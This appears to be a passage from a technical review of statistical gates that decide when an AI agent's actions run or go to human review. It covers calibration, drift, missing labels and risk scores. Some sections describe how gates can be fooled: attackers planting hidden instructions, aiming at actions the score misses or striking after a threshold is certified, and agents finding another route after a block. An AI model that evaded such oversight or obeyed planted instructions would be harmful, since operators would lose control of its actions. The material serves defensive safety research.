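Another reply is to control the worst losses instead of the average. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose one action in 10,000 deletes a database, at a cost of $10,000. The average loss is $1 over all actions, $100 over the worst 1 per cent, and $10,000 over the worst one in 10,000. A limit on the last figure would reveal the severe loss hidden by the overall average, but the calibration set must be large enough to contain such rare cases.

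### How risk accumulates over a task

If each of the 50 actions in a task has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 per cent.

Actions within a task are rarely independent. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, explains which bounds hold without independence. Adding the risks of 50 actions at 1 per cent each gives a ceiling of 50 per cent for the task, however the actions depend on one another. The lower ceiling of 39.5 per cent requires each action's risk to be at most 1 per cent given that all earlier actions in the task were safe. A bound averaged over all actions does not guarantee this. If the harmful actions are concentrated in a few tasks, as few as 1 per cent of tasks could include harm.

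Li tested a two-step system in which language models classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Inputs that were hard at one step were often hard at the other, so failures overlapped and adding the two risks overstated the total. Measuring directly how often at least one step failed gave a bound 13.7 per cent tighter than adding the risks when the sample was large enough, but a looser one when it was too small. Combining a bound for each step with a bound on how often both failed on the same input tightened the overall bound by only 0.6 per cent on average. Li also proves that with three or more steps, knowing how often each pair fails together is not enough to determine the risk of the whole task. Records of single steps or pairs therefore leave the risk of a 50-step task uncertain.

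An operator who wants at most 1 per cent of 50-action tasks to include harm could limit each action's chance of harm to 0.02 per cent, which requires at least 4,999 calibration actions. Calibrating on whole tasks instead requires at least 99 tasks, or 4,950 actions. Actions from the same task depend on one another, so 4,999 actions from 100 tasks are not 4,999 separate pieces of evidence. *CASEL* therefore keeps one random action from each task, which means the first approach would need 4,999 tasks. Opoku and Banahene (2026) explain in *ToolChain-CRC* that when whole tasks are the unit, the steps can depend on one another in any way, and only complete runs have to be exchangeable.

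*G-CARB* compared a gate calibrated on harm per executed step with one calibrated on harm per task. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which material the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to divert it. Without a gate, 13.3 per cent of one agent's tasks included a harmful event. The per-step gate kept harm to 2.7 per cent of executed steps, well within budgets of 5 and 10 per cent, but 13.3 per cent of tasks still included a harmful event. The per-task gate, with a 5 per cent budget, reduced the share of tasks with harm to 3.5 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the per-step gate scored only the proposed action, while the per-task gate could also use the task's history.

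To achieve this reduction, the second gate interrupted about half of this agent's tasks, though the minimum needed to meet a marginal budget is only 8.3 per cent. Another agent caused harm in 22.5 per cent of tasks when ungated. Its minimum was 17.5 per cent, but the gate interrupted 99 per cent. Most of those interruptions happened because the score could not separate harmful tasks from harmless ones early enough.

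Higher confidence requires more data. In *CASEL*'s simulation, 40,000 tasks with one action from each were enough to certify only a limit of 1.4 per cent on the average severity-weighted loss, though the true figure was under 0.5 per cent. With 160,000 tasks, the limit fell to 0.9 per cent. Much of this data was needed because the simulation used Hoeffding's inequality. The exact binomial bound could certify a limit of 1 per cent on the harm rate per task from 299 harm-free tasks, but at 50 actions each, that still means checking 14,950 actions.

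### Averages that hide bad groups

Actions can also meet a limit on average harm even if one group does far more harm than the rest. If a group makes up a share *q* of all cases, an overall limit of α allows a harm rate of up to α/*q* within that group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* applies this to the fields of a tool call. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or payment account, made up about 12 per cent of all fields in its data. An overall limit of 1 per cent would let attackers control up to about 8 per cent of these destination fields.

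The result was much worse on InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions. A gate with an overall budget of 10 per cent let through only 2.9 per cent harmful fields on average, but it let through every destination field that was under attack.

The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, known as group-conditional calibration. With a 1 per cent limit for each high-risk role, the rate for destination fields in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* was between 0.0 and 0.3 per cent across six language models. Each model had 145 to 531 destination fields for calibration, but only 0 to 22 fields for passwords and other credentials. All six models together had only about 91 credential fields, while a 1 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence requires about 300. The shared threshold for pooled roles guarantees only their average rate, so the rate for credentials alone can still exceed the limit.

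Protecting each group separately also reduces how much an agent gets done. In the same work's main comparison, attacks succeeded in 39.7 per cent of attacked tasks without a defence, in 6.0 per cent with a single threshold and in none with a threshold for each role. Agents completed 35.1 per cent of tasks without a defence. When the gate rejected every flagged call, they completed 27.4 per cent with the single threshold and 9.9 per cent with separate thresholds.

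In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback on multiple-choice science questions. They grouped questions by difficulty, set an error limit of 10 per cent and divided the failure probability among the groups. The share of questions answered fell from 84.9 to 47.8 per cent for one model and from 69.5 to 47.5 per cent for another. The benefit is harder to judge, because they defined difficulty by the model's confidence, which they also used as the risk score.

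They required at least 30 calibration cases per group. For a single group, 30 cases without an error support an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence. If the 5 per cent chance that a limit is wrong is divided equally among five groups, each group needs 44 error-free cases to support a limit of 10 per cent. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance, and narrower groups contain fewer cases. A single proposed action has no past cases of its own, so these methods cannot guarantee that it is safe.

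### Missing and unreliable labels

All these bounds depend on knowing which past actions were harmful. When a gate blocks an action or a reviewer rejects it, nobody sees what it would have done. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) calls the outcomes of executed actions "selective and censored" and warns that drawing labels only from those actions biases calibration towards the decisions the system already makes.

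The missing outcomes of rejected actions do not matter if the operator wants a stricter threshold. Actions above the new threshold would be escalated and count as zero loss, so the calculation needs only the outcomes of actions below it, which the gate has already run. If the operator wants to raise the threshold, the records can understate the risk because they omit harmful actions that the reviewer rejected. Suppose a gate escalates 100 actions, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer rejects eight of the harmful ones and approves the other 92. The records then show two harmful actions among 92 executed, or 2.2 per cent. If the operator relies on that figure and lets the gate run such actions without review, 10 per cent of them will be harmful.

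Updating the threshold as new cases arrive does not remove the problem. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that such methods typically assume the true label becomes known for every case, and that few papers study partial feedback.

Every escalation produces an approval or a rejection that could be used for calibration, but these decisions record only what a reviewer thought before the action ran. *Trust or Escalate* predicts human preference, so the majority's choice is correct by definition, whereas a reviewer can approve a command that destroys a database. A gate calibrated on approvals therefore has a bound on how often it runs actions the reviewer would have rejected, which may be very different from a bound on harm.

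The gap between recorded and true harm depends on which dangerous actions reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of dangerous actions and the misses are unrelated to the risk score, a budget of 1 per cent allows a true harm rate of 1.67 per cent. If they mainly miss actions that look routine, the score is likely to be low for those actions too, so the gate will let many of them run while its records show little harm. Where users approve almost every request, an approval is very weak evidence that the action is safe.

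Records can be wrong even about executed actions, because damage may appear late or never be traced to the agent. *G-CARB* detects some leaks by searching outgoing messages for exact copies of planted markers, so it can miss a paraphrased secret. Its guarantee limits only the harm that its rules detect, so the total harm can exceed that limit.

### Audits, simulation and incident review

Random audits can replace a biased set of labels with a representative one. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) gives a method that selects each case for labeling with a known probability and divides the loss on each labeled case by that probability. If an audited action was harmful and had a one-in-ten chance of being audited, it counts as ten harmful actions. An operator can audit risky actions more often than safe ones without biasing the estimate,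 and can check the bound after every new label without weakening it. The method assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution, that auditors label them correctly and that every case has some chance of an audit.

Rare harm still takes many labels to rule out. An operator who audits one action in a hundred at random needs about 300,000 proposals and 3,000 audits to show with 95 per cent confidence that the marginal harm rate is below 0.1 per cent, even if the audits find no harm. For a blocked action, the auditor must either predict what it would have done or let it run. Prediction works only if an expert can foresee the outcome. Running a few blocked actions at random reveals their actual outcomes but causes harm, so it is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

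Simulated execution avoids that harm by running the agent in a copy of its environment. *G-CARB* recorded each agent on 984 tasks without a gate. For each candidate threshold, it then cut each recording at the first action the gate would have stopped and counted the harm up to that point. It proves that this replay matches live use if the agent and its environment behave the same way in both and the gate affects neither before it stops the agent. Claude Code's auto mode does not meet this condition, because the agent learns why the gate blocked an action and can try another route. A developer calibrating such a gate needs recordings made with the gate switched on.

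The marginal harm rate measured in a simulation also depends on how often the simulation includes attacks. In the benchmarks that *Beyond Aggregate Risk* used, 85 to 94 per cent of destination fields were under attack, so the marginal harm rate measured there does not apply to an agent that is rarely attacked. The false negative rate still applies, provided that real attacks resemble the simulated ones.

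The results also depend on how effective the safeguards are assumed to be. In *CASEL*'s simulator, trying an action in a sandbox removes 85 per cent of the failure risk and human approval removes 96 per cent. Under those assumptions, 7.0 per cent of tasks had a severe side effect, compared with 21.0 per cent when every safeguard was half as effective.

Incident review starts from harm that someone noticed and works back to the action that caused it. It supplies confirmed dangerous actions, which a developer needs to calibrate the false negative rate, and it can uncover kinds of harm that auditors did not think to look for. But it is more likely to find harm that is visible, serious and easy to trace. Ninety-nine reviewed incidents can support a 1 per cent limit on the average false negative rate only if future dangerous actions resemble the ones that people noticed. The number of confirmed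 incidents is also only a minimum for the harm done, so it cannot by itself show that an agent is within its budget.

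## What happens to the bound when conditions change

The bounds above hold only if future actions resemble those in the calibration set. Several things can change after an agent is deployed, and each undermines a different part of the proof.

New users change how often each kind of action occurs. If a sales department starts using a coding agent, the agent will send more emails and edit fewer files. If each kind of action is still as risky as before and only the mix has changed, statisticians call this covariate shift. New tools cause more trouble because the calibration set contains no examples of their use.

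A model update can change both the mix of proposed actions and the relation between risk score and harm. The new model may propose different actions in the same situation. If it also produces the risk score, an action scored at 0.02 may be more dangerous than actions with that score were before the update.

The agent may also react to the gate, but the proofs assume that cases do not depend on the threshold. With a gate like Claude Code's, a stricter threshold leads to more second attempts after a block, so a calibration set recorded under the old threshold contains too few of them.

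Hostile content weakens the bound most, because an attacker who plants instructions in a web page chooses what the agent reads. The next case is then not a random draw from any distribution, old or new.

### Reweighting past cases

If only the mix has changed, a developer can count each calibration case according to how common its kind is now. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this idea for conformal methods in 2019, in *Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. The weight of a case is how often such cases occur now, divided by how often they occurred during calibration. For a gate, the condition on the threshold τ becomes

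(weighted loss at τ + *M*) / (sum of weights + *M*) ≤ α,

where *M* is the largest weight the next action could have. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use a condition of this form. When every weight is 1, it is the ordinary conformal formula.

Suppose the calibration set holds 900 file edits and 100 emails, and the new users' work is half edits and half emails. Each edit gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each email a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and *M* is 5, so with a budget of 1 per cent the weighted loss may not exceed 5.05. The gate may therefore let through up to nine harmful edits from the set or one harmful email. Without weights it could let through any nine harmful actions.

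The method needs more data when some weights are large. Even if no calibration action is harmful, a budget of 1 per cent requires 99 calibration actions when the weights are equal, and 495 when they average 1 and the largest is 5. For a tool that never appeared in calibration, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and no amount of old data helps. The operator has to escalate every use of that tool until enough labelled cases exist.

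The method assumes that an action with given features is as risky as before and that the developer knows the weights. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, point out that a model update breaks the first assumption, because the updated model can get a question wrong that the old one got right. They tried one reweighting method, CoFact, on medical, mathematical and science questions, and it released no answers.

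Barber and colleagues took a different approach in 2023, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The developer fixes the weights in advance, for instance by giving recent cases more weight than old ones, and accepts that the guarantee will be somewhat off. The error rate is then at most

α + Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to no more than 1. Each *d*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the distribution of the whole data set would change if case *i* and the new case swapped places. Farinhas and colleagues extended the result to conformal risk control in 2024. If the weighted sum is 0.02, a budget of 1 per cent allows a harm rate of 3 per cent. That would hardly matter with a budget of 20 per cent. An operator usually can't measure the distances, so the formula explains how drift hurts the bound without giving a number to rely on.

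### Moving the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no model of the drift. Their method adjusts the error level from which a threshold is computed. A gate can apply the same idea to the threshold itself:

new τ = old τ + γ(α − loss).

The loss is 1 if the gate ran a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a budget of 1 per cent and a step size of 0.01, each harmful action that runs lowers the threshold by 0.0099. Each action with a loss of 0 raises it by 0.0001, so 99 of them reverse the drop from one harmful action.

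The guarantee comes from adding up these steps. The threshold can never fall more than one step below zero, because there the gate runs nothing, no harm occurs and the threshold climbs again. If τ₁ is the starting threshold, the marginal harm rate over *T* actions is therefore at most

α + (τ₁ + γ) / (γ*T*).

This argument involves no probability, so it holds for any sequence of actions, however they drift. But it limits only the long-run average. If the threshold starts at 0.34, the limit is 1.35 per cent over 10,000 actions and 4.5 per cent over the first 1,000.

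The rule also tightens only after harm has happened. That is tolerable for a weather forecast, where a wrong interval usually does little harm and the outcome is known the next day. With an agent, the first sign of a problem may be a deleted database, and if the damage takes a week to surface, the threshold keeps rising all week. A larger step size makes the rule react faster, but it also makes the threshold rise faster when no harm is observed.

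The rule also does not control the selective harm rate, the share of executed actions that are harmful. If half of all proposed actions are harmful and the risk score cannot tell them from safe ones, a gate with a budget of 10 per cent runs a fifth of the actions, and half of those are harmful.

### Testing each threshold continuously

Anytime-valid tests certify a threshold before the gate uses it. They extend the imaginary gambler from the calibration bounds to a stream of cases. Each candidate threshold has its own account, which starts with a wealth of 1 and changes only when an action scores at or below that threshold. In Khosravi and Huo's version, each such action changes the account by the rule

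new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *b*(α − loss)),

where the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The bet, *b*, has to be fixed before the outcome is known. A harmless action makes the account grow a little, and a harmful one shrinks it a lot.

As with that gambler, if the chance of harm stays at α or more, the account's chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole stream, so the gate can check every account after every action and certify a threshold as soon as its account reaches 1/δ. With 15 thresholds, the operator divides δ by 15. The actions don't have to be exchangeable and may depend on one another and on what the gate did earlier.

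How long certification takes depends on the size of the bet. With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.1, an account must reach 150 to certify a threshold. Khosravi and Huo set the bet from the average result so far. At a budget of 30 per cent, this rule certifies a threshold after about 30 harmless cases in a row. At 1 per cent, the bets are so small that certification takes about 49,000 such cases. The largest bet their proof allows would reduce this to 499, but a single harmful action would then wipe out the account. An operator with a small budget would have to redesign the betting rule.

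A certificate also reflects only the period before it was issued. If an agent behaves well for a thousand actions and then receives an update that makes it reckless, the threshold certified before the update stays in force. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee for released answers therefore requires that a certified threshold stay safe, or that its risk rise by no more than an amount the operator declared in advance. Their basic algorithm never withdraws a certificate. A second version clears all accounts on a schedule, and they estimate that the gate then needs 100 to 400 cases before it can act again. During that time every action would go to a person, and reviewers might face a surge like those that operators of driverless cars have handled.

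### Sixteen transfers between datasets

Kotte tested language models on new kinds of text without recalibrating their thresholds. Thresholds calibrated on names in news articles were applied to social media posts and to Wikipedia, and thresholds calibrated on trivia questions were applied to Google queries. Kotte tested six models on each of the first two changes and four on the third, for a total of 16 transfers. The target was an average error of at most 10 per cent among the outputs the system released.

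A fixed threshold missed the target on 14 of the 16, and so did an adaptive rule at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The exceptions released almost nothing. The third method was a monitor that received the outcome of every case and kept an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold. It never missed the target, but only because it certified no threshold and withheld every output.

The targets were very hard to meet. The models' average error on the new text was between 40 and 84 per cent, so the abstention floor alone required withholding at least a third of the cases. When the task was easier or the target looser, the monitor did release outputs. At the 10 per cent target, it released 65 per cent of the data-extraction answers from one model with 14 billion parameters, with no errors. On news text with a 40 per cent target, it released 97 per cent of that model's outputs with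 an average error of 26 per cent, but the monitor was calibrated and tested on the same kind of text.

The result for the adaptive rule is weak evidence about the method of Gibbs and Candès, because the printed rule moves the threshold the wrong way. Kotte's system releases an output when its reliability score is at or above the threshold, so an error should raise the threshold. The printed formula lowers it, which releases more outputs. The reported figures fit the printed formula. On one transfer, the smallest model released 99 per cent of its outputs with an average error of 0.53, whereas the standard rule would have kept raising the threshold. The same problem limits what can be concluded from a more favourable result, in which the adaptive rule cut the number of missed targets from 15 of 25 to one of 25 when the text changed gradually. The standard rule would probably have missed the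 target in the 16 transfers too, because it controls the marginal rate and the target was a selective rate.

Kotte attributes the adaptive rule's failure to its feedback, which covers only the cases it releases. A gate has the same limitation. After it tightens its threshold, the actions it now withholds may become safe again or even more dangerous, and the only way to tell is to run some of them and risk harm. If conditions keep changing, old trials go out of date and the gate has to repeat them. A monitor that receives every outcome can track the withheld actions at no risk until they look safe. When Kotte ran a monitor that received outcomes only for released cases, it missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers.

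Kotte's formal version of this argument proves something slightly different, because it doesn't rely on missing feedback. Kotte imagines an opponent who makes the first released case an error. The error rate among released cases is then 100 per cent, so only a system that never releases anything can promise to stay within its target at all times. This holds even if a monitor watches every withheld case, because the opponent could behave perfectly until the first release and then cause an error. Full feedback helps against drift that shows up in earlier cases, but it can't protect against a change that begins with the next action.

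### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo designed their method for an organisation that runs its own specialised language model and keeps training it. Their example is a hospital whose contract says that at most 5 per cent of the answers its model releases may fail an automatic check for errors such as wrong dosages. The limit applies to this hospital at every moment, so meeting it on average over many hospitals or a long period is not enough. Conformal Selective Acting samples five answers to each question and uses their agreement as a confidence score. It keeps a betting account for each of 15 thresholds, releases nothing until it has certified at least one threshold, and then applies the most permissive one certified so far.

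Khosravi and Huo compared their own method with nine others. Three choose a threshold once from held-out data, one reweights past cases, two adjust the threshold as errors appear, and three offer no guarantee. In the live experiments, the models kept training between batches of questions. On HEAD-QA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for health professionals, a medical model with 8 billion parameters answered 4,000 questions in 40 rounds. After each round, it trained on the answers that had passed the check. Khosravi and Huo then replayed the results in 20 shuffled streams. The results below are for a budget of 30 per cent.

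| Method | Answers released | Failure rate among released answers | Streams that went over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 90.9% | 27.2% | 0 of 20 |
| Conformal risk control | 16.5% | 4.8% | 0 of 20 |
| Learn then Test | 37.8% | 11.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Conformal factuality (threshold set once) | 48.6% | 14.2% | 1 of 20 |
| Reweighting (Barber and colleagues) | 97.0% | 27.7% | 1 of 20 |
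| Adaptive conformal inference | 99.9% | 28.4% | 0 of 20 |
| SAOCP (a later adaptive method) | 99.8% | 28.4% | 1 of 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 82.3% | 24.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Naive tuning | 99.9% | 28.4% | 9 of 20 |
| Release everything | 100% | 28.5% | 7 of 20 |

Releasing every answer would have produced a failure rate of 28.5 per cent, already within the budget. The method released 90.9 per cent of answers, and withholding the rest lowered the failure rate by only 1.3 percentage points. When the budget was 20 or 25 per cent, below the model's own failure rate, the method released nothing, as did the three methods that set a threshold once. The other six went over budget in most or all streams.

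The method did better on stored answers to eight sets of questions. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, with a budget of 20 per cent, it released 39.4 per cent of the answers. Of those, 11.4 per cent failed, compared with a failure rate of 31.5 per cent among all answers. Across 480 replayed streams it never went over budget, whereas the reweighting method did in 142. These streams repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so they tested repeated checking more than drift. Shuffling the HEAD-QA results likewise mixed early answers with later ones, which removed much of the drift that the training had caused.

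For most agents, the main obstacle is the need for an automatic check. The method checks every answer, including those it withholds, because otherwise it could not certify a more permissive threshold. A program can mark a withheld exam answer, but usually no program can check a withheld email or deletion. Some coding actions are exceptions, such as a patch that the gate can test in a sandbox.

Khosravi and Huo also tried checking only a random share of cases. On maths problems with a budget of 40 per cent, when they checked every case, the first certificate came after 70 cases on average and the release rate was 92.8 per cent. When they checked a tenth of the cases, certification took 705 cases and the release rate fell to 46.7 per cent. The share of streams that went over budget rose from one in 20 to six in 20. Random checks can reduce the cost of labels, but they must still include withheld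 cases.

### Limiting how far an update departs from a trusted version

A developer who updates an agent knows something about the resulting drift that nobody knows about new users or attackers. Both versions of the model assign a probability to every action, so the developer can calculate how much more likely the new version is to take it. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this knowledge to limit the update. It starts from a trusted version whose harm rate is within the budget, and gives each action a probability proportional to

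min(new probability, β × trusted probability).

The cap, β, determines how far the agent may depart from the trusted version. Suppose in some situation the trusted version edits a file 99 per cent of the time and deletes it 1 per cent of the time, while the new version deletes it 20 per cent of the time. With β = 2, the two terms are 0.80 for editing and 0.02 for deleting. Dividing the deletion term by their sum gives a 2.4 per cent chance of deletion. With β = 0.5, the chance is 1 per cent, the same as the trusted version's. A very large β leaves the new version unchanged.

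To apply the cap, the system draws an action from the new version and sometimes rejects it and draws another. With β = 2 in this example, it keeps every edit but only one in ten deletions. The developer can change the budget without retraining the model.

The method uses calibration data from the trusted version to choose β. For each candidate value, it reweights past actions by how much more likely they would become, adds the usual worst-case allowance for the next action, and compares the result with the budget. It starts with the smallest β and stops at the first value that fails. The cap limits the probability ratios and therefore the weights, which reduces the main weakness of reweighting.

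The guarantee allows the average harm rate to exceed the budget α by a small amount that depends on how stable β is. If harm is either 0 or 1, the average harm rate is at most α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε, where ε is the average relative change in β when a different single case is left out of the data. If ε and α are both 1 per cent, the limit is 1.99 per cent. The proof also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation over many rounds of updates, so the experiments use approximations.

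In one experiment, a small language model learned to improve artificial sequences in a task that mimics protein design, where many sequences are invalid. Without a cap, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon became invalid. The method kept the invalid share close to the chosen budget, and budgets above 60 per cent gave slightly better final sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, the method chose which data to collect and met a budget of 20 per cent on three datasets. These budgets are far larger than would be acceptable for most agents, and an invalid sequence in a simulation does no harm.

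The method suits an operator who has a reliable old version and access to both models' probabilities. It can't let the agent use a tool that the trusted version never used, because twice a probability of zero is still zero. It also assumes that the situations the agent faces stay the same. If new users arrive along with the new model, the trusted version's harm rate may be out of date.

### When an adversary chooses the cases

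A conformal bound only limits how often harmful actions with low scores occur. In the earlier example with 999 calibration actions, nine harmful ones scored below the threshold, and the bound held because such actions were rare. An attacker who finds one can try to trigger it in every task, and the gate will run it each time. A low false negative rate doesn't prevent this either, because it depends on the mix of attacks in the calibration set, and the attacker can pick the kind that the score misses.

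The three repairs fail against an attacker in different ways. Reweighting requires knowing how common each case has become, which the attacker can change at will. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee, which holds for any sequence of actions. But at a budget of 1 per cent, the attacker can add 99 harmless actions for each harmful one and make the harmful one as damaging as possible. The attacker can also wait until a betting account has certified a threshold, then attack.

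Khosravi and Huo tested a mild form of this threat by rearranging questions into 16 unfavourable orders, such as easy ones first and hard ones later. Adaptive conformal inference went over budget in 15 of the 16 cases and the reweighting method in 12. Conformal Selective Acting stayed within budget in all 16, but in nine of them it released nothing. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes it as non-refusing in every case. The test did not include new questions written to fool the score, or an adversary who changed tactics after seeing what the gate released.

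An operator facing a real attacker can still rely on limits that don't depend on how often anything happens. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the production database, no instruction hidden in a web page can change that. A daily spending cap of $100 likewise limits each day's loss from unauthorised payments to $100, even if every payment is fraudulent.

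## Experiments on how well risky actions can be recognised

The number of actions a calibrated gate has to escalate depends on how well its risk score separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. Researchers usually measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that the score rates a random dangerous action as riskier than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

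Even with an AUROC of 0.85, a gate would stop a large share of harmless work. The table shows the false positive rate when the gate has to catch 90 or 99 per cent of dangerous actions, assuming that the scores of harmless and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Harmless actions stopped to catch 90% of dangerous ones | Harmless actions stopped to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
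| 0.70 | 71% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 17% |

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in an experiment on competition maths, reported in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They used Learn then Test to decide when a model could stop reasoning and answer, and compared three models with different confidence scores. All three met their error targets. One score was so uninformative that the procedure chose overly strict thresholds, and the model used extra computation to reach a higher accuracy than the target required. Another took only a few distinct values, so the threshold could move only in jumps.

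Most experiments on risk scores test whether a score predicts a wrong tool call or a failed task, because a program can check those. Failure differs from harm, since a patch that fails its tests may do no damage, and an agent can leak a password while completing its task.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. For each task, one agent did the work and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the project's files but not run code. During the work it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In another condition, it had to search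 the finished patch for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

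The size of the error depended considerably on when the estimates were made. Estimates fell as the work went on, and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average was 10 points too low. But they fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop did little to help distinguish the two. Estimates were high again once a finished patch was available.

Estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45 per cent, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an obscure browser setting. The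 estimate rose to 82 per cent after the agent produced a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Overconfidence alone does not harm a calibrated gate, because conformal methods use only the order of the scores. Rescaling GPT's after-work estimates to fit known outcomes cut the average gap between estimated and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1, but it did not change their order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Under the bell-curve assumption, a gate using that score to catch 90 per cent of failures would also stop about 84 per cent of successes.

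A newer model was just as overconfident but ranked its chances better. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 suitable for the test, its average forecast was 61.7 per cent, but it solved only nine (10.3 per cent). Its forecasts distinguished solved from unsolved problems with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, and five of the other 70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence can rank cases but needs recalibrating before it can be used as a probability.

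Training can improve the ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small agent state its confidence, *c*, at every step of a task and rewarded it with 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. In recordings of household tasks, text games and online shopping, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

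Part of that gain came from the agent's position in the task. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86, probably because failing attempts tend to run longer. With the influence of both removed, the trained confidence still reached 0.63 to 0.81. Hathidara found that the trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A gate needs something closer to the second ability, since it has to pick out the bad action within a task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of four models did not consistently outperform a score based on the step number alone.

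Coding agents can also check their work by writing and running tests, but passing these tests is weak evidence that the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7 per cent also passed tests hidden from the agent.

### Token probabilities and repeated samples

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. If the probabilities are low or spread over many options, the model is uncertain, and reading them takes almost no extra computation. Another method, which takes more computation, is to run the model several times and check whether the results agree. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

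Both methods miss errors that a model makes consistently. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. One of them, Qwen, gave many trivia answers with a semantic entropy of zero, meaning every sample agreed, and some of those answers were wrong. No entropy threshold can separate these errors from the correct answers that also had zero entropy.

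The effect was largest at strict targets. When the model Ministral answered biomedical questions, entropy scores could not bring its error rate below 15 per cent unless it withheld nearly all its answers. Phillips and colleagues then added a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. The combined score generally gave fewer errors for the same number of answers and brought the error rate closer to the target. Adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest medical questions, where the models made so many errors that the probe was difficult to calibrate.

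Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared these methods on tool-use tasks for agents, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They used five models and measured how well each score predicted whether a completed task had succeeded. The average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for the model's assessment of its own record and 0.71 for agreement between the actions taken in repeated runs. These averages overstate the performance of all three methods because they use the best-performing variant for each model and task set.

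Token probabilities were especially erratic. A task has many steps, and their probabilities can be combined in different ways, such as taking the average or the lowest. For one model on the telephone tasks, changing the method moved the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.23, which is far worse than guessing. Agreement between repeated runs could also mislead. One model succeeded on only 11 per cent of the telephone tasks, so its runs often agreed because they had all failed, and the AUROC for one measure of agreement fell to 0.34.

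Bouchard and Chauhan calculated most of these scores after the task was over, so a gate could not have used them. Comparing whole runs also means carrying out the task several times, which is possible only where the extra runs do no damage. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only the next action, as a gate could, the AUROC on the airline tasks was at most 0.59.

### Probes and trained risk models

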